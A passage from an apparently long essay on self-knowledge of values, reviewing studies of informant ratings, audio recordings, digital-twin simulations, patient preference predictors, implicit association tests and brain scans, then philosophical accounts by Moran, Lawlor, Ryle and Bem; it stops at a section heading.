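The prediction that others judge a person's flattering traits better than the person does held only for verbal ability, and even there the classmates weren't very accurate. Pupils judged their own creativity at least as well as their classmates did, contrary to Vazire's result. *Believing in one's abilities* reviews this and later studies and describes a similar pattern, in which people are often blind to their own verbal ability but at least somewhat accurate about their creativity and numerical ability.

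The design favoured the pupils. They rated themselves on each ability immediately after being tested on it, when their impression of how they had done was fresh, while their classmates rated them at the end of the session. The classmates also weren't necessarily friends. Still, the results suggest that desirability alone doesn't determine who judges better. Neubauer and colleagues think feedback matters too. A pupil who gets monthly marks in mathematics can use them to correct her view of her ability, but she gets no such marks for her devotion to her family.

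### Four days of sound

Personality tests and speeches in a laboratory may not show how people usually behave. To study everyday behavior, Tenney, Vazire and Mehl (2013), in *This Examined Life*, had eighty students wear a small device called the Electronically Activated Recorder for four days. It recorded 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes, and the students couldn't tell when it was on. Coders listened to about 300 clips per student and noted whether they could hear the student laughing, arguing, typing, watching television and so on.

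Beforehand, each student rated how much she did each of these things compared with the average person. Tenney and colleagues scored her self-knowledge as the correlation between her ratings and the recordings across 17 behaviours. Suppose she thinks she laughs far more than average, argues about as much as others and watches little television. The more closely the recordings match this pattern, the higher her score.

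The average score was only 0.17, and individual scores ranged from about −0.5 to 0.7. The students' parents, friends and partners scored about the same, at 0.18. Students with higher scores had better relationships according to these informants (a correlation of 0.33). Self-knowledge may make people easier to live with, but people may also learn what they are like through close relationships.

Vazire and Mehl, in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, had analysed recordings from the same students differently. For each behaviour, they asked whether the students who thought they did it more than others really did. Across 20 behaviours, students' ratings of themselves had an average correlation of 0.26 with what the recordings showed, as did their informants' combined ratings. The average for a single friend was 0.23. Although students and their combined informants were equally accurate on average, the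 results differed widely between behaviours.

| Behaviour | Own ratings | Informants' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Arguing | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Spending time with others | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Attending class | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Talking one-on-one | −0.06 | 0.25 |

The study had fewer than 80 students, so many of these differences could be due to chance, though those for arguing, attending class and talking one-on-one were statistically significant. Vazire and Mehl also asked 61 other people to predict the results, who expected people to judge themselves more accurately than others could on every behaviour except laughing, where they expected a tie.

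The measurements had several sources of error, so the low correlations don't show that people know almost nothing about what they do all day. Three hundred 30-second clips amount to two and a half hours of sound, and a student may have had an unusual week. Many informants lived in another town. The ratings also required everyone to guess how much the average person argues or laughs. Self-ratings and informant ratings together predicted the recorded behavior better than either did alone, so a person who wants to know how she behaves should probably ask a friend as well as herself.

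Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. Vazire and Mehl describe a study of heart-failure patients in which spouses' ratings of how well the patients could cope predicted survival over four years, even after accounting for the patients' own ratings. In another study, spouses' ratings of a patient's hostility were associated with calcium deposits in the patient's arteries, while the patient's own ratings were not. But *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments* (Beer and Vazire, 2017) tested the asymmetry model against two days of recordings from 87 people and found modest effects.

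All this evidence concerns traits and behaviour. If the woman wore the recorder, it would show how often she talks to her daughter and is at the office at seven. Vazire and Mehl acknowledge that their method misses inner experience and broader actions such as helping someone. A long phone call to a client would sound much the same whether she made it out of ambition or kindness.

### Outsiders' forecasts

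Predicting what someone will do is a better test of whether other people understand her. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Predictions about Dating Relationships*, MacDonald and Ross (1999) asked university students, their roommates and their parents how good the students' relationships were and how long they would last. The students were more optimistic and confident than the others, but their forecasts tended to be less accurate. An earlier Newswise report on the research (1997) describes the roommates as the best forecasters, followed by the parents.

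Yet the students' ratings of their relationship's current quality were better predictors of whether it would survive the year than their roommates' and parents' ratings of its quality. The students apparently knew when things weren't going well, but failed to use this when asked about the future. A person in this position could get a better forecast by describing her relationship honestly and letting someone else predict whether it will last. Even then, Gordon, Thorson and colleagues warn in *Toward a Science of Relationship Forecasting* that accurate predictions for specific couples remain difficult.

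The psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning found a similar error about generosity in 2000. Before a charity daffodil sale at Cornell University, 83% of the students they asked predicted they would buy at least one flower, but they thought only 56% of their fellow students would. In fact, 43% did. In another experiment, participants predicted they would give away an average of $2.44 of a $5 payment and that others would give $1.83. People who actually received the money gave $1.53.

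These students predicted strangers' behavior more accurately than their own because they used different evidence. They judged strangers by a rough idea of how people usually behave, but probably judged themselves by their good intentions, without allowing for circumstances such as being late for class with no cash. However, someone who knows only that 43% of students buy a flower can't tell which students will, and Epley and Dunning's averages don't show whether the students who promised most also gave most.

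Generosity is closer to a value than laughing or typing is, and the woman could learn from this. If she plans to leave work at five once her current project ends, she should ask how many colleagues with the same plan did.

People close to a person also have some idea of her preferences. Couples' guesses about each other's preferences for activities such as cleaning a room or playing board games correlate at about 0.57 with the partner's own answers, compared with 0.44 for college roommates. For new products, one study of spouses found a correlation of only 0.27. Intimacy probably helps, since *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010), a review covering 263 samples, found that it matters for accuracy about personality. But *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception* (Swann and Gill, 1997) found that people in longer relationships were more confident about their partners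 but not consistently more accurate, perhaps because some rely on what their partners wanted years ago.

### Another person's experience

Other people can help someone predict her own feelings even when they know nothing about her. In 2009, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, from which they could imagine the date. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, and their errors were about half as large.

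Most of the women nevertheless thought the photograph and profile would be the better guide. This is understandable, since the other woman was a stranger who might have had quite different tastes. But different people react in much the same way to five minutes with the same man, whether he is charming or rude, and the other woman had experienced details that imagination leaves out.

The method should work less well where people differ more. A report from one lawyer who left her firm to spend more time with her children could mislead another who needs the company of colleagues, so the woman would do better to ask several people in circumstances like hers. The results also concern enjoyment, and other people's reports are a better guide to what someone will enjoy than to what she values. A lawyer who cares for a sick parent may report a miserable year and still be sure that she spent it on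 what mattered most to her. The women's predictions were also judged against their own ratings after the date, so the experiment tested how well they predicted their feelings, on the assumption that they could report those feelings afterwards.

### Personality from Facebook likes

A computer model can take the place of a human informant. In 2015, researchers tested this with 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire and shared their Facebook "likes" (pages they had marked to show approval). A statistical model learned which likes went with which questionnaire scores, then estimated the personalities of people whose scores it hadn't used. On average, its estimates correlated at 0.56 with people's self-ratings, compared with 0.49 for ratings by a Facebook friend.

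The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the friends, because they filled in a 10-item questionnaire and shorter questionnaires contain more random error. Spouses, the best human judges in the study, did about as well as the model. The model needed about 10 likes to match the accuracy of a work colleague and around 300 to match that of a spouse.

The likes were behaviour, although people may click on a page partly because their friends will see it. The rest of the method depended on self-report, since the researchers used self-ratings both to train the model and to score it. If a man described himself as calm but his likes resembled those of anxious people, the researchers counted the difference as the model's mistake, even if his wife would also have called him anxious.

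The researchers partly avoided this circularity by also predicting outcomes such as substance use and physical health. The computer's estimates predicted some of these better than people's own personality ratings did. This is better evidence that likes can reveal something people leave out of their self-descriptions, though many of the outcomes also came from questionnaires. It is still only evidence about personality, and knowing that the woman is conscientious doesn't settle whether her conscience is mostly about her clients or her children.

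### Simulating one person's answers

Language models can use much richer material, such as a person's own account of her life. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and his colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

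The second round matters because people don't always repeat their own answers. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, participants gave the same answer about 81% of the time. The simulations matched the first answers about 69% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the second figure by the first:

normalised accuracy = 69% / 81% ≈ 0.85

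The simulations gave the wrong answer to nearly a third of the questions, so a score of 0.85, though impressive, doesn't mean that they were right 85% of the time. Simulations based only on a person's age, sex, race and political views already scored about 0.71, which means that much of the accuracy didn't depend on knowing the individual. In economic games, where participants made decisions about money, the normalised correlation between the simulated and real decisions was about 0.66, lower than for the survey.

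In 2025, Olivier Toubia and his colleagues built similar simulations, often called digital twins, from the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions. The twins matched about 72% of the answers the researchers had held back, while the people themselves repeated about 82% of their answers when asked again. But when a related team compared twins with the people they simulated in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, the average correlation was only about 0.2.

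Both results can be true. If 80 out of 100 people support a policy, a program that answers "support" for everybody is right 80% of the time, but it doesn't identify the 20 who disagree, and its answers have no correlation with people's actual answers. The correlation is more informative for someone hoping to learn about herself, because she can look up what most people think without building a twin. Random error in people's answers can't explain such a low correlation. If their answers had a reliability of 0.6, a twin that predicted their true opinions perfectly would still reach a correlation of about 0.77 (√0.6).

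Some of the survey questions do concern values, such as people's moral and political views, but the simulations are both built from self-reports and scored against them. Suppose the woman tells the interviewer that her family comes first and ticks the same answer in the survey. A simulation that repeats this answer is scored as correct, and if she ticks it again two weeks later, her answers count as consistent. If she is sincerely wrong about herself, the simulation will repeat her mistake and still be scored as correct.

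A model trained on choices avoids this particular problem. In 2025, Marcel Binz and his colleagues published Centaur, a model trained on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in psychological experiments. It often predicts what people will choose next better than models that psychologists designed for a specific task. But even a perfect prediction of the woman's late evenings wouldn't show what she values, any more than the evenings themselves do.

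### Patients who cannot speak

Predictions of what a person wants matter most when nobody can ask her. If a patient is unconscious, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. In 2006, David Shalowitz and his colleagues reviewed studies in which patients and their relatives separately answered questions about hypothetical treatments, such as whether the patient would want resuscitation after a severe stroke. The relatives' answers matched the patients' 68% of the time. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't make the relatives more accurate.

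Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use a survey of the treatments many people would want to estimate the wishes of an unconscious patient. The estimate would be based on the answers of people similar to the patient in characteristics such as age, sex and religion. In 2024, Brian Earp and his colleagues went further and proposed training a language model on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, together with her medical records and any earlier decisions about treatment. This might pick up a view that few people of her age and background share, but no one yet knows how accurate it would be.

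One objection is that a prediction from group statistics ignores the patient's reasons. Suppose 80% of women like the patient would refuse a ventilator. She may have refused too, but on religious grounds unrelated to their reasons. Critics think respecting her means acting on her own values, not on a correlation between her age and her wishes. Defenders reply that most patients care more about getting the treatment they want than about how doctors work out what that is, and that a relative who guesses wrong doesn't respect the patient's reasons either. This reply seems strong when the relatives have no idea what she wanted, but it is weaker if her husband remembers a conversation about exactly this situation. Most proposals would use the prediction to assist relatives, not to replace them.

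Relatives may also defer to a number from a computer even when they know something that was missing from its data. A model trained mostly on one part of the population may be least accurate for patients whose views are unusual in that group.

Predictions about treatment come closest of all these to predicting values, because a choice between a longer life and a more independent one can express what a person cares about most. But researchers can score them only against what people said about an imagined illness while they were well enough to answer. A woman who says at forty that she would never want to live in a wheelchair may find at sixty that she wants to go on living in one. A predictor that perfectly reproduced her earlier answer would then recommend the wrong treatment.

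## Association tests and brain scans as substitutes for self-report

A model that learns from what people say about themselves also learns their mistakes. Some researchers have therefore looked at responses that people can't easily control, such as how fast they press a key or how their brains respond to a picture. Perhaps the reaction times of the woman with the late evenings would show that her career comes first, even if she would be ashamed to find that out.

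### Sorting words against the clock

In 1995 the psychologists Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji argued that past experiences can influence people's behavior even when introspection doesn't detect them. Because a questionnaire wouldn't detect such influences either, they called for a way to measure them in individuals, as *Implicit association tests for all* recounts. Greenwald and two colleagues published such a measure, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in 1998. People taking the test only sort words or pictures and never state an opinion, so psychologists also hoped it would detect attitudes that people knew they held but wouldn't admit to. According to *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021), more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles have reported research using the IAT.

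Suppose the woman takes a version about family and career. Words such as "daughter", "promotion", "joy" and "agony" appear one at a time, and she presses a left or right key to sort each into its category. The test has seven blocks.

| Block | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (practice) | Family | Career |
| 2 (practice) | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
| 3 and 4 | Family or pleasant | Career or unpleasant |
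| 5 (practice) | Career | Family |
| 6 and 7 | Career or pleasant | Family or unpleasant |

The score comes from the combined blocks, where two categories share each key. If she associates family with pleasant things more strongly than she does career, she should be faster in blocks 3 and 4 than in blocks 6 and 7. A computer takes the difference between her average times and divides it by the standard deviation of her response times, so that people who are slow or erratic in general don't get extreme scores. Slightly simplified:

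score = (average time in blocks 6 and 7 − average time in blocks 3 and 4) / SD of her times

If her averages are 820 and 700 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 300, she scores 120 / 300 = 0.4. By common conventions that is a moderate preference for family.

The score only compares her associations with family and work. She could get 0.4 because she loves both but loves family slightly more, or because she dislikes both but dislikes work more. The choice of words can also affect the score. Greenwald and colleagues warn that people respond slowly to words that are hard to sort, which can make a category look less closely associated with pleasant things than it is. If the career words were "equity" and "billing", she might be slow because she was briefly unsure what they had to do with careers.

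The famous career–family IAT wouldn't answer her question, because it measures how strongly people associate men with career and women with family. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* reports an average score of 0.33 in the direction of that stereotype, but someone could share it and still put her own career first.

### What one score is worth

Greenwald and colleagues report that association test scores from two sittings correlate at 0.50 on average across 58 studies, while consistency within a single sitting averages 0.80 across 257 studies. They interpret this to mean that about half the variation in single scores reflects something lasting about the person. Roughly another 30% is consistent within one sitting but does not carry over to the next.

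A reliability of 0.50 leaves a lot of doubt about one person's score. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 across people, which is fairly typical, the formula gives a standard error of 0.4 × √0.5, or about 0.28. The 95% band around the woman's score of 0.4 then runs from about −0.15 to 0.95, which is from a slight preference for career to a strong preference for family.

The test's defenders don't dispute this. Greenwald and colleagues say that a single score isn't accurate enough to diagnose an individual, and they recommend repeating the test and averaging the scores, as doctors do with blood pressure. In one dataset on associations with alcohol, the average of eight tests over two years had a reliability of 0.89. If the woman's eight tests averaged 0.4 and their errors were independent, her band would narrow to about 0.2–0.6.

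Averaging removes random error, but it keeps anything else that is stable in how she does the task. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023), in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes Contributing to Responses*, used statistical models to separate the associations behind people's responses from the processes that help them respond correctly. In six datasets on race, with 2,036 people tested twice, the processes that help accuracy were adequately stable, but the associations were not. The associations may change with circumstances, or they may be stable but hard to measure. Either way, an average of eight tests may reliably measure, in part, how she handles awkward sorting tasks.

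### Predicting what people do

A noisy test could still be useful if it predicted behaviour that self-reports miss. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), a review that Greenwald led, pooled 122 research reports and found an average correlation of 0.274 between IAT scores and behaviour, judgements or physiological responses. The average for self-reports was higher, at 0.361, but they were worse predictors on socially sensitive topics, where people may distort their answers.

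In 2013 the psychologist Frederick Oswald and his colleagues reviewed studies of racial and ethnic discrimination and found an average correlation with IAT scores of about 0.15. They concluded that the IAT predicted discrimination no better than simple questionnaires. Greenwald's earlier review had found a correlation of about 0.24 for behaviour between Black and white people. He and his colleagues replied that Oswald's team had included outcomes there was no reason to expect the test to predict. More recently, *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* related IAT scores to 250 outcomes and found an average correlation of 0.079.

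The last column of the table converts each correlation into a rough statement about individuals. The conversion assumes scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve. Guessing would give 50%.

| Source and measure | Average correlation | Share of above-average scorers who are also above average on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwald's 2009 review, self-report | 0.361 | 62% |
| Greenwald's 2009 review, IAT | 0.274 | 59% |
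| Oswald's 2013 review, IAT | about 0.15 | 55% |
| *A Comparative Investigation*, IAT | 0.079 | 53% |

Individual studies differ widely from these averages. A 2019 synthesis covered 217 reports on behaviour towards social groups, with 36,071 participants. The average correlation was 0.37 in studies with the most favourable methods and 0.02 in those with the least favourable. One of the favourable features was close agreement between the IAT and self-reports. The test therefore seems to predict best when asking people would have given much the same answer, which is a problem for anyone who wants a substitute for self-report.

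Researchers still dispute whether the test adds anything to self-report. That synthesis found that the test and self-report each made a small separate contribution. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (Schimmack, 2021) finds no evidence that the test measures a separate, implicit attitude, or that it improves predictions enough to matter in practice.

### People can predict their own scores

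IAT scores often correlate weakly with questionnaires about the same attitudes. For years many psychologists took this as a sign that people don't know about the attitudes the test measures. In 2014 Adam Hahn and his colleagues tested this by telling participants they would take five IATs, each about a different social group, and asking them to predict their results. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, even though the same people's questionnaire answers matched their scores poorly.

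A man may notice slight unease around some group and think it unjustified. He reports his considered view when asked on a questionnaire how he feels about the group, but reports the unease when a researcher asks him to predict his score. On this explanation, the correlation is weak because he is answering two different questions, and he was already aware of both answers.

Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, pooled 17 exact replications that Hahn had run or closely supervised. People's predictions correlated with their own test results at about 0.56 after a statistical correction, and at 0.37 online. Like the correlations for rental homes, these correlations are calculated within each person, so a person may still misjudge how strong her scores are or how she compares with others.

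This helps explain why people who can predict their scores are often surprised by them. In experiments that Goedderz (2023) describes, people were surprised to hear they had a racial bias until they had paid attention to their reactions. People also choose gentler words for embarrassing results. Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, had people predict their results on IATs about foods, and found that predicted scores people called "moderate" or "strong" for foods tended to be called "mild" for social groups. The woman might likewise sense that thoughts of work please her more than thoughts of home, but call it a slight preference.

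Successful prediction doesn't prove introspection, though, because people may infer their scores from other things they know about themselves. The philosopher Jules Holroyd argues that people know their implicit attitudes only by observing their own behaviour. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that Hahn's participants predicted their results before taking the test, so they couldn't yet have observed their behaviour on it. This objection is weak because they could have observed relevant behaviour earlier in their lives, such as crossing the street to avoid a group of young men.

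Experiments give some support to both sides. Morris and Kurdi, in *Awareness of implicit attitudes*, tested online participants on a much wider range of subjects. Participants predicted their own scores considerably less accurately than Hahn's had, but still much better than outsiders who knew only their demographic details. *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* points out that people already know a lot about familiar subjects such as racial groups. In four studies with 4,448 participants, the researchers created new attitudes and pushed the implicit and explicit ones in opposite directions. People's predictions were then either unrelated to their scores or accurate only for those whose two attitudes happened to agree. This is good evidence that people infer their implicit attitudes, at least when those attitudes are only minutes old.

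The dispute matters less to the woman than to psychologists. She has had years to notice her reactions to family and career, so she could probably predict her score roughly, whether by introspection or inference. Greenwald and colleagues now define "implicit" as "indirectly measured", which doesn't imply that the attitude is unconscious. Hahn's results don't count against the test under this definition, but they remove the main reason to expect it to reveal something a person couldn't find out by paying attention.

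### When the score changes and conduct doesn't

If the associations behind IAT scores help cause behaviour, changing them should change behaviour. In 2019 Patrick Forscher and his colleagues pooled 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, that tried to change scores on the IAT and similar tests. Many procedures shifted scores, usually by less than a third of a standard deviation, but changes in behaviour were generally trivial. The changes in scores also didn't explain the few changes in behaviour.

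This is weaker evidence against the test than it seems. Most of the studies used a single brief session, and a small change in scores may not be detectable in behaviour when both measures are equally noisy. A test can also be a good measure of attitudes even if a procedure changes the scores without changing the attitudes, just as a thermometer can measure a room's temperature even though warming the bulb in your hand doesn't heat the room. But if the procedures did change only the scores, a person can't assume that a shift in her own score means that she has changed.

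The defenders' best reply is that a slight tilt can affect many applicants over thousands of hiring decisions, even if a correlation of 0.15 is too weak to predict much about one manager. Gawronski (2019) accepts that scores aren't pure readings of bias, but argues that the criticisms don't make implicit bias irrelevant to discrimination. Both points seem right. They justify using the test to study an organisation or a country, but they don't help someone who wants to know her own values, because one person's score can't be averaged over thousands of people.

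### Predicting choices from the brain

Brain scanning seems to avoid the difficulty of sorting tasks, because the person only has to look at something. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes with nerve cell activity, in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels.

Smith, Camerer and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, tested whether these responses could predict choices people hadn't yet been asked to make. Participants in the scanner looked at pictures of snack foods without choosing anything, and chose between the foods afterwards. The researchers fitted a model much like the one for rental homes, with brain responses in place of size and kitchen quality.

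A model with thousands of voxels can fit a small set of choices by chance, so a fair test has to use choices that were not used to set the model's weights. Smith and colleagues predicted choices among new items and the choices of new groups of people. They claim only that the predictions were accurate enough to show that the approach is feasible.

In a similar study, *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) used brain scans to predict which of two food packages people preferred. The predictions were up to 61.2% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure comes from the best-performing brain regions, so it may slightly overstate the accuracy to expect. In Cash and Oppenheimer's experiments, the weights that people stated predicted 81.5% of their later choices among three options, without a brain scan, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

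In 2017 Alexander Genevsky, Carolyn Yoon and Brian Knutson scanned 30 volunteers while they decided whether to give money to real projects on a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small region involved in anticipating rewards, helped forecast which projects would reach their funding goals weeks later, but the volunteers' decisions didn't. So a scan can contain information that someone's choices leave out, though here the information was about what strangers would fund. Perhaps initial interest is much the same from person to person, while final decisions depend on personal considerations. If so, the scan picked up the part of the response that was least distinctive of the individual.

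### From activity to a state of mind

Suppose a scan shows strong activity in the woman's nucleus accumbens when she sees her firm's logo, and a friend concludes that she loves her job. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference because the friend is inferring a mental state from activity in a brain region, whereas experiments usually put people in a mental state and record their brain activity.

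Inferring a mental state from activity in a brain region is risky because most regions take part in many activities. In 2011 the marketing consultant Martin Lindstrom wrote in the *New York Times* that people literally love their iPhones, because the sound and sight of a ringing iPhone activated the insula, a region he connected with love and compassion. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack and dozens of colleagues wrote to the newspaper that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies.

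Poldrack had worked out the strength of such an inference in 2006, for Broca's area, which is famous for its role in language. In a large database of experiments, the area was active in about 19% of comparisons that involved language and about 8.5% of those that didn't. For someone who starts with even odds that a task involves language, seeing activity in the area raises the probability to

0.19 / (0.19 + 0.085) ≈ 0.69

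That is some evidence, but far from certainty, even for one of the best-known links between a brain region and a function. No one has comparable figures for caring about one's family for its own sake.

A decoder, a model trained to make predictions from patterns of brain activity, improves on this. Its makers don't have to guess what a region does, because they can measure how often the predictions are right. But training it requires examples with known answers, and for preferences those answers are people's choices or ratings. A decoder trained on what the phone-scrolling student picks at midnight learns to predict her midnight choices, but it is still unclear whether those choices show what she values. If shame makes the woman rate photographs of her family too high, a decoder trained on her ratings will reproduce the error, as would a simulation built from her survey answers.

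The scientists could avoid this problem by training the decoder on topics where she has no reason to distort her answers, such as snacks and holidays, and then showing her pictures of her family and her office. Her shame couldn't corrupt the training. But they would have to assume that a brain pattern that accompanies wanting a chocolate bar means the same thing when she is looking at her daughter. They couldn't check this without answers about her family that they already trusted, so they would be back to reverse inference.

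### Association, wanting and caring

Neither instrument measures caring about something for its own sake. An IAT with pleasant and unpleasant words measures how readily someone associates two things with good and bad feelings. Some versions come closer to measuring motivation by using "I want" and "I do not want" as categories. Greenwald and colleagues report that, for one of these, participants first had to eat at least eight salty crackers in two minutes to make them thirsty. Thirst is useful for testing such a measure because, unlike a value, it is easy to create and quench.

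Repeating either the test or the scan would give better evidence of something lasting. If the woman took the test every three months for two years and leaned towards family each time, in busy and quiet periods, she would know that the association wasn't a passing mood. She could weigh that result alongside her reports and her conduct, and it would deserve more attention if it surprised her. But it still wouldn't show how she ranks her values. A father whose son is seriously ill may visit the hospital every afternoon even though he dreads each visit. He would probably be slow to sort "ward" and "joy" with the same key, and a decoder trained on his snack choices might predict that he would stay away.

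## Finding out what one wants or making up one's mind: the gambler and the mother

A father who dreads the hospital but visits his sick son every afternoon doesn't need an association test or a brain scan to know that he will go tomorrow. He knows because he has decided to go. Relying on tests and scans assumes that what a person cares about is a fact someone could discover. Some philosophers think this leaves out the person's own part in settling what she cares about. Others think she does have to find out, though she has evidence that nobody else has. A gambler who has resolved to stop is a good example for the first view, and a mother who wonders whether she wants another child is a good example for the second.

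### Learning about a belief by looking at the world

The philosopher Gareth Evans gave a famous statement of the transparency method in 1982, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. In his example, someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, and you answer by considering whether there will be one, which means thinking about armies and alliances.

Whether war is coming and whether you believe it is coming are separate facts, so it is strange that evidence about armies can tell you what you believe. In 2001, the philosopher Richard Moran explained this by arguing that you are making up your mind, not detecting a belief that was already there. To believe something is to take it to be true, so once you have concluded that war is unlikely, you have also settled what you believe.

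Moran extends this to desires, fears and intentions. Someone who says "I don't know what I want" may suspect that she has a wish she hasn't admitted, or she may not have decided. If she hasn't decided, she has nothing to discover yet, and she forms the desire by working out which option is worth wanting. On this view, a person also answers "What do I value?" by deciding what is worth valuing.

He doesn't claim that people can want whatever they like. Thirst comes over a person whatever she thinks of it. But the desire to change jobs depends on reasons. If she learns that the new job has longer hours and a worse boss, she should stop wanting it, and usually she will. Caring about family or honesty seems more like wanting to change jobs than like thirst.

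### The gambler at the table

Moran takes the example of the gambler from Jean-Paul Sartre. The man has sincerely resolved to stop gambling. When he next comes near the tables, he expects the resolution to hold him back, but finds only the memory of having made it.

On Moran's account, the gambler goes wrong by treating his resolution to stop gambling as a fact about his psychology and asking how strong it is. The resolution is only as strong as his grip on the reasons for it, such as his debts. Any forecast that he will stay away depends on his still being resolved, so he can't use the forecast to strengthen the resolution. If he needs that reassurance, he is already less resolved and so less likely to stay away.

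He can't ignore his record either. Moran describes two ways for such a man to evade responsibility. He can announce that his past doesn't count because he has put it behind him. Or he can tell his wife that she knows the odds as well as he does and should plan accordingly. In the second reply, which sounds admirably realistic, he treats his own conduct as something he can predict but not control. His wife may reasonably rely on the odds, since she doesn't decide whether he gambles.

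The statistical attitude can also be self-fulfilling. The gambler may reason that he is bound to slip at some point, so he might as well place a small, controlled bet tonight. Every such bet worsens his record, and as the record worsens, it predicts his behavior better and his decisions seem to matter less.

Moran is right that a forecast can't replace a decision, but it can improve one. If the gambler has broken his resolutions on nine paydays, he can use that record to decide what to do on the tenth, and it gives him good reason to let his wife hold his bank card.

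### What a perfect instrument would leave out

Moran's case against relying on measurement starts with a woman in therapy. She becomes convinced, on good evidence, that she feels betrayed by a parent who has died. But when she thinks about the parent, she can't conclude that the parent betrayed her. She can therefore report the feeling as her therapist might, without being able to endorse it.

Moran then supposes that she knows her attitudes instantly, without having to interpret anything, and is never wrong about them. He thinks that something would still be missing. She would be like a mind-reader reading her own mind, because what she thinks of her parent would have no bearing on what she feels.

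A similar point applies to the woman who works late. Suppose a scanner could show with 99% accuracy that she cares more about her career than her family. She would still have to decide whether to go on living that way, and a second scan wouldn't help. If her daughter asked whether she was coming to the concert, and she replied that the scanner gave a 30% chance, the daughter would rightly feel that her mother hadn't answered. Measurement misses a person's authority to make and keep her own commitments, which she has even if someone else can predict her better than she can.

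Still, Moran allows that people sometimes discover what they want. A woman who can't decide about a job flips a coin, gets heads, and wants to flip it again to make sure. A second flip can't confirm anything, because she has just shown that she won't abide by the coin. But her dismay at the first result may have taught her that she doesn't want the job.

### The mother by the crib

In *Knowing What One Wants*, Lawlor (2009) thinks that this sort of discovery is routine. Her example is Katherine, a young mother watching her son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. Katherine can't tell whether they are an answer, a question or a stray thought, but she feels that there is a fact about whether she wants a second child and that finding it out matters a great deal.

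So she starts to notice that when she puts away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn, and that when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy, she feels something that could be envy. She tries saying to herself "I think I want another" and notices whether she resists it. She may also replay her daydreams on purpose and find that the child in them is always just like her son. In that case, perhaps she wants his childhood over again rather than a second child.

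Lawlor calls this causal self-interpretation. Katherine asks what keeps causing these images and feelings, and looks for the desire that best explains them all. She isn't asking whether a second child would be a good idea. For example, she could not have found her desire to have her son's childhood again by thinking about what is worth wanting.

Lawlor describes two signs that Katherine is right about what she wants. The desire explains why her mind keeps returning to these scenes, and the scenes change once she has named it. She starts to wonder how they would manage rather than whether she wants a child, and feels new hope or excitement.

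Neither sign is conclusive, as Lawlor admits. Some people find uncertainty so unpleasant that they accept the first answer, live by it, and feel settled. Katherine may also keep the baby clothes for a while to try the idea out, so being able to live with an answer for a few months doesn't prove it correct.

### Inference from conduct and inner speech

Gilbert Ryle held in 1949 that people know themselves in much the same way as they know others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the two kinds of knowledge differ at most in degree, since a person is always present to observe her own behaviour and can eavesdrop on her own silent monologue.

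The psychologist Daryl Bem turned a similar idea into a theory of self-perception. He argued that when the inner signs of an attitude are weak or ambiguous, a person infers the attitude from her behavior and the circumstances. He used the theory to reinterpret a 1959 experiment in which students did very dull tasks and then received either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, the students who got $1 later rated the tasks at 1.35 on average, and those who got $20 rated them at −0.05. Bem suggested that the students paid $1 concluded they must have quite liked the tasks because, unlike those paid $20, they had no obvious financial reason to praise them.

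In 1967 Bem described the experiment to outsiders and asked them to guess a student's rating. Their guesses followed the same pattern as the students' ratings. This shows that an observer could have reached the ratings by inference, but not that the students did. The students may instead have changed their opinion because they felt uncomfortable about having lied for a dollar.

Peter Carruthers (2011) thinks that a single "mindreading" system interprets both other people's minds and one's own. It works from sensory information, which includes inner speech and mental images. A person can hear a sentence in her head without interpreting it, but hearing it doesn't tell her what attitude it expresses. The thought "things will look up", for example, could be a judgement or merely a wish. The encyclopedia credits this example to Annalisa Coliva, who uses it against a different theory. Katherine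 likewise can't tell what attitude "have another" expresses just from hearing it in her head.

These theories fit the finding that people who chose between rental homes reported their own priorities better than paid observers could. The choosers may have inferred their priorities too, from more evidence than the observers had. But Moran's account suggests that participants who had adopted a rule, such as taking the larger home, knew the rule because they had made it. Timothy Wilson, Nisbett's co-author, conceded in 2002 that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses when the conscious self is the cause. People may therefore know best the attitudes they formed by deliberating, and have to infer many of the others.

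### Wanting what one thinks one should

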